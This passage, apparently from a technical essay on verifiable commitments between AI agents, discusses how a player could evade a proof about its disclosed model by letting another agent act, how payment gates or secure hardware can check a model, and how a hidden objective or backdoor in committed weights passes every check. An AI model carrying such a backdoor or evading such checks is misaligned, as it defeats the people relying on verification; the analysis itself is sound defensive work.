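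| A second agent acts for the same owner | Not visible | Not visible | Not visible |
| Arithmetic varies between runs | Honest reruns can disagree | No difficulty, because nobody has to rerun anything | No difficulty for the whole-number version |

The hardest problem is that a second agent can act in place of the disclosed model. A player can prove that its disclosed model answered "cooperate" and then have another program or an employee do the opposite. A proof about the model's computation cannot show that the computation controls what the player does.

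A gate between the agents and the world can close this gap. For example, a bank could release a payment only if the instruction carries a valid signature or proof from the disclosed agent. The gate is also a referee, but a much simpler one than Tennenholtz's shared device, because it only checks the signature or proof and doesn't run either player's model. It works for actions that have to pass through it, such as payments or access to a server. It can't enforce a promise not to do something that the owner could do by other means.

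All of these methods address fidelity and do not improve legibility. With the two that work with secret weights, a player could receive a flawless proof that a network produced its answer from the committed weights and still have no idea what that network will do on the next input. A hidden objective or backdoor passes every check because it was already in the weights when the owner committed to them.

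Secure hardware can let players test a network without disclosing its weights. They could agree on a set of test situations, run one player's secret weights on them inside the hardware's protected area, and have the chip sign the results. The other player would then know for certain how the network behaved in those tests, but would have only the usual statistical evidence that it would behave the same way elsewhere.
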